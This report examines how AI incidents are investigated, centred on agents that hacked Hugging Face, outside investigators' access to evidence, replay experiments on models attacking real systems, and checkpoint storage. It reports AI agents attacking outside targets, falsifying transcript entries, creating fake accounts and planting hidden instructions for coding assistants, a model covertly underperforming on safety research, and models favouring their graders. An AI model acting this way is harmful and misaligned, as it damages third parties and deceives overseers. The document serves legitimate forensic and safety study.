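OpenAI moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from where researchers had kept them, and began rekeying the checkpoints, which means encrypting them under new keys so that the old keys no longer open them. In a July 28 update to its public incident page, OpenAI (2026) had already written that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the prototype. The checkpoint found the next day may have been a sibling of the prototype, so it does not contradict that statement. It does show that a company can lock a model's weights before it knows where all the closely related checkpoints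 are. Barnett warned that ordinary training scatters copies, and OpenAI, searching its own systems with every reason to be thorough, needed almost a week after the first lockdown to find the last checkpoint.

This is close to the sealed option in the previous section. OpenAI applied it to the research model's family but not to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. OpenAI has not mentioned optimizer state or said who holds the new keys, how long it will keep the checkpoints, or who may approve an experiment on them. It also has not said whether the exact checkpoint that ran from July 8 to July 13 is in storage. An investigator would need that checkpoint for a replay, because a related one with slightly different training might behave differently.

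OpenAI's plans focus much more on stopping activity than on preserving evidence. Under the new rules, a severe alert pages staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The company is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers the page, but an automatic halt will save only what engineers have programmed it to save. OpenAI is adding sensors and a common standard for monitoring, which should leave better logs. Its examples of decisions that need a clear owner during an incident are pausing, isolation, containment, notification and restoration. Preserving evidence is not among them, though the list may not be complete.

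### What the outside investigators received

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices, in three visits. OpenAI had planned only the first. Their material grew each time.

| Visit | What OpenAI provided | What they learned about its completeness |
|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | At first about 80 transcripts and 150,000 message-board entries; later some 200 more transcripts and the full set of 1.2 million entries | They had too little time and information to judge |
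| August 5–6 | The same transcripts, about 285 in all, with more time and answers from staff | The transcripts held a minority of the relevant activity; OpenAI later put the share at roughly 30% |
| August 15–16 | 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had | The transcripts held most of the relevant activity |

The final collection contained about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. The 1.2 million entries were mostly fragments of files, because agents had to split a file into hundreds or thousands of short pieces to post it. The entries formed more than 70,000 messages and files when reassembled.

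OpenAI staff chose the first set of transcripts by searching for signs of known steps in the intrusion, such as mentions of particular flaws. A search like that finds more of what the company already knows about. For the last set, they took every ExploitGym transcript from July 7 to July 13 that mentioned the main message board, a rule that outsiders can understand and test.

To test how complete their collection was, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board, leaving out file fragments, and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. It found the exact action for 93, identified only the agent responsible for six, and failed on one. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their collection produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts record a bit over 90% of it. A sample of 100 is small, so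 the true figures could be several percentage points lower. The figures also cover only the main board. OpenAI estimates that this board carried at least 95% of the unauthorized messages that passed through the package server, and agents also exchanged some files through outside services.

This is good coverage for an incident of this size, but it came late. On August 3, the investigators asked for broader data but offered to go ahead without it if they could describe the limits. OpenAI chose to go ahead without it because collecting everything would take much longer, then reversed that decision after further tests showed how much was missing. If the work had ended in early August, the public report would have been based on about a third of the relevant activity. During the third visit, the investigators also learned that about 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified.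 As far as the investigators could tell, these were all small tests.

The two reports are hard to reconcile on that last point. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. Those logs may be separate from the transcripts the investigators read. If so, the logs are the better evidence, and an outside investigator should ask for both.

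### Gaps in the evidence

Some of the missing activity was lost when containers were occasionally reset to an earlier state. Each reset erased the latest part of the transcript and of the agent's own memory, but left messages already on the board. One agent found messages that it had written but did not remember sending, and the investigators found no record of them in its transcript. The investigators estimate that, after the agents discovered the board, resets removed 3% to 4% of their activity. Readers can't check this figure because OpenAI redacted part of the method as confidential. Other transcripts seem to stop too early. In one case, an agent posted a message to the board two hours after its transcript ended.

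The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each agent's run but none for the actions in between. OpenAI told the investigators that reconstructing these times was not feasible with the time and computing power available, although it retrieved exact times for 20 actions as a check. So the investigators looked for moments when an agent learned the time, for instance by asking the computer for the date, and estimated the rest from the number of steps in between. They tested the method by hiding a known time and predicting it from its neighbors. In about 139,000 tests, half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds, and 99.8% were within five minutes. But the tests overrepresented stretches with many known times, and estimates near the beginning or end of a transcript could be hours off. The estimates are precise enough to show how the attack spread over four days, but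 they might not settle which of two agents found something first.

OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, a week after agents had stolen administrator credentials for the new server and a day after others had taken over machines in the same cluster, so agents could have deleted or edited messages before the copy was made. Wijk and colleagues think deletions or edits are unlikely to have changed much, because the attempts they saw had failed and agents had little reason to try. However, their transcripts end on July 13, so they could not check the later days, when deletion was easiest. OpenAI did not know about the problem before July 19, so it could hardly have made a special copy sooner. Routine copies to storage that agents could not reach would have given the investigators earlier versions to compare with the July 20 copy.

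Around 01:30 UTC on July 12, in the middle of the attack, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment for unknown reasons. Those that stopped included all eleven that the investigators' analysis had identified as the attack's most important coordinators. The investigators suspect that an outside process killed them, since the agents had not been discussing a shared deadline, but they did not examine the final entries to confirm this. OpenAI's report does not mention the event. Even people with access to the transcripts could not tell what had ended much of the attack, though a scheduler's log might have recorded the cause.

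The last weakness is that the investigators relied on agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days. The same model had also powered some of the attackers. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that it made mistakes, was sometimes biased toward the agent it was reading about, and could have misled them without their noticing. In one case it summarized a malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the change was malicious. The investigators' claims about the agents' motives deserve more caution than their message counts and tracing of individual messages, which are easier to check.

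### Questions that needed the model

Wijk and colleagues write that they could not query the research model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers had no access either. The investigators could use GPT-5.6 Sol, including a version with fewer restrictions, but they describe using it to read and sort records. No outsider put the research model back into a similar situation to see whether it would attack again.

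OpenAI learned a good deal from saved transcripts alone. It reviewed millions of recorded attempts from past training and tests, and found that cheating had increased during the training runs behind the incident. In one of those runs, the overall rate of unauthorized communication between agents stayed about level, but more serious violations, such as sharing data they should not have shared, rose sharply. Stored training attempts can therefore show when a behavior grew, and reviewing them takes fewer resources than testing a series of checkpoints. OpenAI also ran one of its safety monitors over transcripts from the incident and reports that the monitor would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript tested. This experiment did not need the suspect model because a monitor only has to read what the agent did.

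Transcripts are much less useful for determining what the agents would have done under other conditions. OpenAI built a new test to measure how often a model attacks computers outside its task, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model received the instructions and software setup of OpenAI's public products. This claim implies that customers face far less risk than the incident suggests, but OpenAI does not name the model it tested. If it was a model other than the research prototype, the result is weaker evidence about the one that led the attack, and outsiders cannot repeat the experiment on the prototype because it is locked away.

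Locking the weights was a reasonable response to a model that had just helped break into another company. But the investigation began within a week of the lockdown and ended with the model still locked, so the preserved copy has so far been no more useful to the outside investigators than a deleted one. It has value as evidence only if someone eventually gets permission to access it.

### The dispute over independence

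OpenAI decided which period the investigators could study. It could also remove any non-public information from their report, except a general description of its scope and terms. It limited the report to 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while the investigators' private version had more than 100. The agreement did not cover OpenAI's own investigation, safeguards or plans for repair. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

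Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as July 7 to July 13, while Wijk and colleagues say it formally began on June 26. The difference is small in practice because nearly all their transcripts date from July 7 or later.

A critic on the LessWrong page for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* argued that nobody should regard the report as truly independent, because METR and Redwood's access to future incidents and their free computing were "entirely dependent on OpenAI's goodwill". In the critic's view, OpenAI therefore gained the good publicity of an outside investigation without the scrutiny. The critic praised the investigators' work and blamed OpenAI for the terms.

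Wijk and colleagues concede part of this in a footnote. METR's work depends on good relations with AI companies, and they knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident. They write that this affected their judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They still stand by their substantive conclusions, and say that OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions except where marked. They think OpenAI was forthcoming and that its cooperation sets a strong precedent.

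The critic is right about the incentives, and the footnote makes them hard to dismiss. The investigators' account of what the agents did from July 8 to July 13 is still fairly strong evidence, even though every file in it came from OpenAI. The investigators tested the early transcripts, found that most of the activity was missing and got a much better set. Their report also contains findings that are uncomfortable for OpenAI, including the falsified entries.

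The investigation does not show whether OpenAI preserved what it should have. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and their task did not include checking its claims. The account of the June 27 decision, the old server's storage, the reimaged machines and the locked weights therefore comes mainly from OpenAI. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped validate key findings, but OpenAI had retained it as an adviser to assist OpenAI's lawyers.

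### What METR wants from future investigations

METR had published its recommendations for investigating such incidents on July 28, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. It wants investigators to examine what "motives" lay behind the behavior and how training and working conditions produced them. Ideally, independent researchers would conduct or at least review these investigations.

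The agreement with OpenAI covered part of that plan. Wijk and colleagues list three of its questions that they could not take up:

- whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how the behavior arose in training and how developers could correct it

Each of the three needs a different kind of saved evidence. For the first, investigators would need transcripts from other weeks and other tests, including the period before July 6. For the second, they would need to run the model under changed conditions. For the third, they would need earlier checkpoints and the stored training attempts. OpenAI has shown that it kept many of the training attempts, but it has not said how far back the checkpoints in its restricted storage go.

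Practical arrangements during the three visits affected what the investigators could learn. They could question nine OpenAI researchers about how the company had assembled the data. OpenAI raised the limit on how much text the investigators' AI readers could process from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute, and switched off filters that had been blocking material about hacking. The investigators still could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for each new set of files, so they could request only what they already had some reason to think existed.

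## What experiments on saved models can reveal

A transcript records the reasons a model gave for its actions, but those reasons can mislead. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking tests that should have had no internet access. The models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic concluded that they attacked because they believed it. Anthropic withdrew that conclusion in September after a longer study that included rerunning the models with altered evidence. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased toward whatever let them continue, and that it should not have relied on their stated beliefs.

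*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses an invented case to show what access to a model's weights adds to an investigation. A financial firm's AI assistant starts steering clients toward a fraudulent product. The firm has the logs, so it can look for a planted instruction or a corrupted document. Only the developer, which has the weights and the training data, can test whether somebody poisoned the training. A regulator who sees only the assistant's answers can only draw weaker conclusions. With the weights, an investigator can also compare two versions of a model weight by weight, search for hidden triggers, and measure the activity inside the network as it processes a given text.

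For many experiments, the investigator only has to run the model in situations they choose, which an operator could allow without handing over the weights. An operator could meet METR's request to run the models involved in such incidents by giving this kind of access, if it can prove that the model it offers is the one that ran.

### The UK institute's replay

The most detailed public replay comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. In July 2026, AISI was giving models hacking challenges that required them to retrieve hidden data from a practice network. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had left internet access on and some safety filters off, and its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on July 28. The technical report, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, lists 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live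 internet in 122 attempts.

In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried and failed to slip malicious code into a real open-source project. It submitted the code, created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to approve it, and planted hidden instructions for AI coding assistants. Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quoted the researchers, who had the whole transcript by then, as still unsure how far the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario.

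In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the model from just before it submitted the code. They used compaction, a routine feature of long tasks. When the text grows too long for the model to read at once, the software replaces it with a summary and the model continues from there. The researchers generated a summary for that moment and changed its contents while keeping the model and its task the same.

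In every run they replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones. They then made up to 16 edits suggesting that the maintainer was a real outsider or that the model was on the real internet. For example, they added that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise and that the attack would have consequences for real people. They ran each model 25 times at each of nine levels, from no edits to all 16, for a total of 225 runs per model. Another AI model simulated the tools and websites, so nothing reached the internet.

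The added facts made no difference to how often Mythos 5 attacked, and it continued in all 25 runs even with all 16 edits in place. But when the researchers questioned it directly instead of letting it work, only about four edits were enough for it to usually answer that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the 16 edits, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs.

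Correcting the model's mistaken belief about the maintainer changed its answers but not its actions, so that belief cannot be the main explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues stress that even a direct prohibition sometimes failed. That is alarming, but it is also informative that the prohibition worked in the other 22 runs, when 16 facts had not changed the model's actions.

One weakness of the design is that the edited summary cast doubt on the plan but still listed the attack among the model's next steps. This is fairly close to the original situation, in which Mythos 5 had written the plan itself. But the result provides little evidence about whether a model that has not yet started such an attack would begin one.

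In the original test, nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs included unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is about one in five runs from the start of the challenge, compared with every run when the replay began just before the attack. An investigator who reported only the replay figure would badly overstate how often the model takes such actions. The institute's replay used one of the nine transcripts, and Anthropic also examined the other eight.

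### What the replay showed about the cause

The institute also asked the models whether the maintainer was real and checked their arguments against a list of 15 invalid ones. The most common, appearing in 90% of answers, was that an AI must be running the project because it contained a file of instructions for Claude, though many human programmers keep such a file. In 12% of answers, the model treated the date, 2026, as a sign of a fake environment, although the date was correct. Every invalid argument supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and Mythos 5 used more of them than any other model tested.

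Mythos 5 also grew surer of this as its attack went on. The researchers repeated their question after every turn in 25 runs and had another model judge the new evidence. In 18 of the runs, that evidence pointed away from any link between the maintainer and the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". They suspect that training rewarded models for reaching conclusions that let them finish the task, but they had no access to the training process and describe their evidence for this as indirect.

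The replay also suggested why the summary of Mythos 5's reasoning in the original record contained a refusal to continue, even though the model did continue. Similar refusals appeared in 15% to 45% of the replayed transcripts, depending on the model, and the researchers think a separate model that writes the summaries produced them. Someone with only the log might have concluded that Mythos 5 had refused and then continued anyway.

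To see whether the incident was a one-off, the institute built 100 simulated hacking challenges and ran eight models on each one two to five times.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it stopped short |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
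| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's zero result is less reassuring than the other. The model mostly stopped because it predicted that the attack would be impractical, so it might go further where attacking is easier.

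OpenAI reports in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that it paused internal access to a model after failures that its existing tests had not captured. It built new tests from those failures before restoring limited access.

### Different causes behind similar attacks

In September, Anthropic used a similar method to study four incidents separate from the institute's. Its researchers restarted models from chosen points in the transcripts and changed the evidence the models saw. This let the researchers distinguish between attacks that look much alike in a log.

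In one incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. When researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, the model's behavior barely changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In another incident, Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company and assumed it was allowed to attack. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, it went ahead much less often. Developers would presumably need to fix these two faults in different ways.

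The third case best shows the risk of relying on a single record. An internal research model broke into other people's accounts and stopped as soon as it identified the accounts as real. When the researchers reran it from points in the same transcript, it continued the attack in most of the new runs. Anthropic concludes that the original stop may have been luck, though the transcript alone makes it look like the model could reliably stop itself.

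In a simpler check on Mythos 5, researchers showed fresh copies of the model each tool result from the PyPI incident without the preceding history. The fresh copies were much more likely than the original had been to read those results as signs of a real system. The evidence was the same, so something in the history, perhaps the unfinished task, had changed how the model read it. Measurements of the model's internal activity weakly suggested that it sometimes sounded more certain than it was.

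### Following a behavior through training

These experiments describe a finished model. To find out when a behavior arose, investigators need measurements from several points in training.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) from Apollo Research and OpenAI studied whether reinforcement learning teaches models to please whoever scores them. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that had included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed whose preference it followed. Later versions followed the grader's preference more often.

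The final checkpoint alone would have shown that the model favored its grader, but not that the preference grew during the run, and a skeptic could have blamed an earlier stage of training. Comparing the checkpoints gives strong evidence because they all come from the same run. Teaching a model a new belief alters its weights, so an investigator should do this only on copies.

OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) describes tests of GPT-6 Astra, which staff had seen abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during safety research. OpenAI gave the model matched coding tasks, presented either as safety research or as research on making models more capable. It completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was presented as safety research and about 16% when it was presented as capability research, without saying that it was holding back. The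 earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

The two models differ in much more than one stage of training, so comparing them leaves many possible causes. OpenAI narrowed the search by finding that the gap grew during reinforcement learning. It also found that the drop was associated with ethical doubts on the model's part, but it did not identify the exact cause. A series of checkpoints can show which part of training to investigate, but the cause may remain unknown.

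Such a series can also provide evidence against a suspected cause. Anthropic searched the stored transcripts of its reinforcement learning runs for the biased reasoning behind the PyPI attack. It found examples, but they did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the training tasks did not directly reward this reasoning. In a separate experiment, adding more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a test the company had kept out of training.

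That search used records and no old checkpoints, and so did the review of past training attempts that OpenAI conducted after the Hugging Face incident. Such records cover only situations that came up in training, but investigators can test an old checkpoint in a situation that nobody thought of at the time, such as the incident itself.

Investigators may not need to test every checkpoint. If a behavior becomes more common during training and never less common, they can find where it increased by testing the middle checkpoint, ruling out the half of the series where the change did not happen, and repeating. With 64 checkpoints, this takes about six rounds. But each round needs enough runs to measure the behavior, and distinguishing a 2% rate from a 10% rate takes roughly 140 runs per checkpoint.

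### Why a replay may not reproduce the event

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random. Two runs from the same starting point can therefore part ways within a sentence. If a model shows some behavior in a fraction p of its runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent replays is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose the behavior occurs in 2% of runs. A single replay will miss it 98% of the time, so one clean replay is weak evidence that the model lacks the behavior. The chance of seeing it at least once in 100 replays is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%, and reaching 95% takes 149 replays. With 25 replays, the number the institute used at each setting, the chance is only about 40%. Twenty-five were enough for Mythos 5, which attacked almost every time, but would be too few to rule out a rare fault in a model. Rare faults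 matter when many agents run at once. Among 1,200 agents, the number on OpenAI's message board, a 2% behavior would appear about 24 times.

The formula assumes that the replays are independent. A hundred runs from one badly written summary are all affected by its mistakes, and they provide little evidence about other situations.

Saving the random seed does not guarantee that a rerun will reproduce the original output, because computers round numbers and the order of the arithmetic affects the result. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 afterwards leaves 0, while subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1. Servers process several requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which a GPU adds numbers. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which token the software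 picks when two are almost equally likely, and the model then continues a different text.

An investigator who has the weights and the exact transcript can feed the recorded text back into the model and read off the probability it gave to each token it produced, without sampling any new tokens. This can show whether a decision was typical or a fluke. It works best for short choices, such as which tool to use, because a model can express the same longer action in many different words.

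The world around the model also changes as companies repair flaws and websites remove pages. Dehghantanha and Homayoun add that a provider may update a model without announcing it or route requests to different models behind one name, so an outsider may unknowingly test the wrong model. A group of agents is harder still to replay. An investigator replaying one participant in the Hugging Face attack would have to supply the messages that hundreds of others were posting at the time.

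The institute handled this by having an AI model imitate the outside world, but the model under test may detect the imitation. In 89% of GPT-6 Astra's runs on the 100 challenges, its output correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated. The institute therefore left GPT-6 Astra out of the main analysis of the incident replay.

Noticing a test can distort the results in either direction. A model may attack more readily than it would in real life if it thinks its targets are fake, or behave better than usual if it realizes somebody is testing its conduct. Mythos 5 raised this second possibility in only 2% of its runs, though it identified the test's purpose 45% of the time when asked afterwards. Newer Anthropic models raised it much more often and attacked less.

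The institute therefore can't tell how much of the newer models' improvement is real. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

Access to the weights might help settle this. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that turns a model's internal activity into text. One copy of the model learns to describe the activity, and a second copy learns to rebuild the activity from the description. If the rebuilt version is close to the original, the description must contain much of the information in the activity. When the tool was applied to Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, it revealed cases in which the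 model's internal activity represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this.

This would let an investigator discount replays in which the model had recognized the test without saying so. But the training rewards accurate rebuilding and does not directly reward true descriptions, so a fluent description can still be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods, and an incident investigator would have to do the same.

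### What optimizer state adds

None of these experiments requires optimizer state, which is mainly useful for retraining from an earlier checkpoint without a suspected ingredient. That test also requires a control run from the same checkpoint with nothing changed. If the behavior returns only in the control run, the ingredient probably caused it.

Without optimizer state, the training algorithm has to rebuild its averages from scratch, and its first steps may be too large or go in an odd direction. It is uncertain how much this matters after thousands of steps. In reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its own data, the control run would drift from the original anyway. The investigator would therefore need several runs of each kind, which few organizations could pay for with a large model.

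Optimizer state also holds traces of recent training. The gradient is the list of adjustments that one batch of examples calls for. With a common setting of the Adam algorithm, the first average changes at each step like this:

new average = 0.9 × old average + 0.1 × current gradient

A gradient's share of the optimizer's running average of gradients halves about every seven steps, and less than 1% of it is left after 44 steps. The average of squared gradients has a half-life of about 700 steps at a common setting, but squaring removes the direction of each adjustment. The optimizer state therefore covers only the last stretch of training before a save. An investigator could calculate a step's gradient exactly from the gradient averages saved just before and after that step, but checkpoints are usually much further apart.

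Investigators could use the saved optimizer state to check whether recent training was pushing the model toward the bad behavior. They would calculate which adjustments make the behavior more likely and see whether the average saved in that state points the same way. This use is speculative, and no published study appears to have used optimizer state as evidence about an incident. Dehghantanha and Homayoun's inventory of AI evidence lists weights, checkpoints and training logs but not optimizer state.

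Adam stores two averages for each weight, so at equal precision a full checkpoint takes three times as much space as the weights alone. An operator that can't keep everything should probably save the weights from many points in training, and keep optimizer state only for the last checkpoint before the trouble began and the one nearest the halt.

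## How long it takes to save terabytes of model state

Large training runs usually store different parts of a checkpoint at different precisions, which makes a full checkpoint about seven times the size of the weights, compared with three times if every part used the same precision. In an emergency, all of that data has to move from GPU memory to durable storage before the scheduler ends the job or the servers lose power.

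### The size of a checkpoint

In a common setup, the GPUs calculate with 16-bit weights, which take 2 bytes each. A single training step often changes a weight by too little to register at that precision, so the system also keeps a 32-bit copy, at 4 bytes, and applies the changes there. Adam's two running averages take another 4 bytes each. For each parameter, as engineers call the individual weights, the total is

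2 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 14 bytes

A model with a trillion parameters has 14 TB of state to save, compared with 2 TB for the 16-bit weights alone. The state of the random number generator and the position in the training data add very little.

Published figures are close to this. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) gives 980 GB for a model with 70 billion parameters, or 14 bytes per parameter. MLPerf Storage, an industry benchmark run by MLCommons, uses 912 GB for a model of that size and 15 TB for one with a trillion parameters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 840 GB for 70 billion parameters, or 12 bytes per parameter, because it leaves out the 16-bit weights. Omitting them loses little, since software can recreate them by rounding the 32-bit copy.

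Newer low-precision formats can shrink a checkpoint a lot or hardly at all, depending on which numbers they apply to:

| What the system stores | Bytes per parameter | Size for a trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights only | 2 | 2 TB |
| 16-bit weights, 32-bit copy, 32-bit averages | 14 | 14 TB |
| 8-bit weights, 32-bit copy, 32-bit averages | 13 | 13 TB |
| 16-bit weights, 32-bit copy, 8-bit averages | 8 | 8 TB |
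| 16-bit weights and averages, no 32-bit copy | 6 | 6 TB |

Training with 8-bit weights makes the checkpoint only 1 TB smaller, because 32-bit numbers make up most of it. Andersen, Shah and colleagues (2026) used the smallest of the full formats for the language models in *Anatomy of a Data Pipeline in Deep Learning Training*. An operator shouldn't convert a checkpoint to a smaller format during an emergency, because rounding discards information needed to resume training exactly.

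The number of GPUs does not change the size of a checkpoint. Large runs usually train several copies of the model, called replicas, in parallel. Each replica processes different examples, then the replicas combine their gradients and make the same change to their weights. They should be identical after every step, so a checkpoint needs only one replica, plus the random state and data position of each.

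An investigator might still want to compare the replicas, because a faulty GPU can miscalculate without reporting an error, and its replica could then drift away from the others. Hashing each replica in GPU memory would reveal a difference without writing every copy to disk. Some systems divide the optimizer state among the replicas to save memory. There is then no spare copy of that state, so losing one server leaves the checkpoint incomplete.

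### From size to time

The minimum time to save a checkpoint is its size divided by the storage bandwidth, the amount of data the storage can accept each second.

| Bandwidth | 2 TB (weights only) | 14 TB (full checkpoint) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 GB/s | 3 minutes 20 seconds | 23 minutes |
| 100 GB/s | 20 seconds | 140 seconds |
| 1 TB/s | 2 seconds | 14 seconds |

When time is short, an emergency save should probably write the weights first, because most of the experiments in the previous section need only those. At 100 GB/s, an operator with half a minute could store all the 16-bit weights but less than a quarter of the full checkpoint.

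### The stages of a save

All the GPUs have to save the same training step, so each save starts with a plan that sets the step and what each GPU writes. In *Cosmos 3* (2026), a report on AI models for robots and other physical systems, a separate process makes this plan on CPUs while the GPUs keep training. Reusing the plan from one save to the next removed about 60% of the checkpointing overhead.

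Each GPU then copies its shard into host memory, the main memory of its server. The weights must not change during the copy, or the checkpoint would mix two different steps. Training does not have to stop completely, because most of a step is calculation and the weights change only at the end. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that starts the copy between steps, lets the next step begin, and uses a "mutation fence" to delay any change to the weights until the copy is complete. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) describes a similar overlap between copying and training.

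Once the host has its copy, the GPUs are free and the server writes the data to storage in the background. Engineers call this asynchronous checkpointing. In a synchronous save, the GPUs also wait for the write to finish.

The last stage is to confirm that every shard has arrived. MLCommons counts a save as complete only when the slowest process has finished, and an investigator should apply the same standard.

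After a halt, the GPUs have no next training step to run, so asynchronous saving no longer speeds up training. It is still useful because it separates a short stage that needs the GPUs from a longer one that needs only the host.

### Why the first copy can be quick

Suppose that 1,000 GPUs hold one replica of the trillion-parameter model. Each has 14 GB to copy. *DataStates-LLM* (2024), an earlier paper on the same system, gives the capacity of the link between a GPU and its host as more than 25 GB/s. All the GPUs copy at once, so the whole 14 TB could reach host memory in

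14 GB ÷ 25 GB/s = 0.56 seconds

Real systems have often been much slower. The 2024 paper lists reported speeds of about 1 to 6 GB/s for earlier checkpointing systems. One of them, Gemini (unrelated to Google's model), took about three seconds to copy a 9.4 GB shard. Andersen and colleagues measured 8.4 seconds for an 18 GiB (19.3 GB) checkpoint on a single recent GPU, or about 2.3 GB/s. At that speed, the 14 GB shards would take about six seconds. An operator should time the copy on its own cluster before building a halt procedure around the half-second figure.

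The copy in host memory is volatile, so a power cut before the write to storage finishes destroys the checkpoint. A forced kill can also destroy it if the saving software is part of the job. In the Beam system, a separate service writes the checkpoint to storage, so a copy that has reached host memory can still be saved after the job crashes. That design would also help in an emergency halt, unless the halt order also stops the service.

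Host memory can also run short. Andersen and colleagues point out that each unfinished save holds its own copy of the state, so copies pile up if training produces them faster than storage can accept them. To prevent this, their test system finished each write before starting the next. An emergency save on such a system might have to wait for a routine one. With eight GPUs per server, each server would need 224 GB of host memory for two saves at once, which large training servers can usually spare if engineers have planned for it.

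Some research systems try to shorten the pause further. *GoCkpt* (2025) spreads the copy over several training steps and uses gradients to bring the older parts up to date. On small models, this reduced the interruption to three or four milliseconds. In a halt, however, the copy would be complete only after several more steps, which the operator may not want to allow. Part of the saved state would also be calculated rather than copied directly, and an investigator would need to know that.

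*Checkmate* (2025) describes a more promising approach for emergencies. It sends the gradients to separate machines as they cross the network, and those machines keep their own copy of the model up to date. When a halt order arrives, the operator already has a copy that is at most about a step old, and the GPUs don't have to do any more work. In the paper's tests on a four-server cluster, saving after every step with ordinary methods made training 9.5 times slower when the saving was synchronous and 8.45 times slower when it was asynchronous. Checkmate requires a second set of machines with enough memory for the whole state.

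### Measured speeds

Saving a checkpoint can be slow on an ordinary setup. Andersen and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, on one NVIDIA H100 GPU. Saving its 18 GiB checkpoint took 28.6 seconds to a local solid-state drive and 57.7 seconds to another server over a network file system. The local save ran at about 0.7 GB/s, although the drive can write at 4 GB/s.

Much of that difference is probably due to software. *Understanding LLM Checkpoint/Restore I/O Strategies and Patterns* (2025) compared programs for saving models with 3 to 13 billion parameters on 4 to 16 GPUs. The fastest program wrote up to 3.9 times as fast as DataStates-LLM and up to 7.6 times as fast as TorchSnapshot, mainly because it grouped many small writes into one large file. An operator may therefore be able to speed up emergency saves without buying new storage.

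For very large checkpoints, the main public evidence is MLPerf Storage, a benchmark that builds a simulated model state in memory, writes it to storage ten times and then reads it back ten times. StorageReview's *MLPerf Storage v3.0* reports that the fastest entry in the September 2026 round, from Everpure (formerly Pure Storage), wrote the state of a 1.25-trillion-parameter model in 17.74 seconds. Nebius' *MLPerf® Storage v3.0 results* describes an entry at the slower end of the same round, in which a cloud company's object storage wrote a 70-billion-parameter checkpoint from eight machines. For the 2025 round, the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Aurora's DAOS and Lustre excel in MLPerf Storage Benchmark for large-scale AI* reported nearly 1 TB/s on the Aurora supercomputer, enough to save a 405-billion-parameter model in under ten seconds.

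The table converts these speeds to GB/s and works out how long 14 TB would take at each.

| Storage | Measured write speed | Time for 14 TB |
|---|---|---|
| One server, network file system | 0.3 GB/s | About 12 hours |
| One server, local drive | 0.7 GB/s | Almost 6 hours |
| Cloud object storage, eight client machines | 21 GB/s | 11 minutes |
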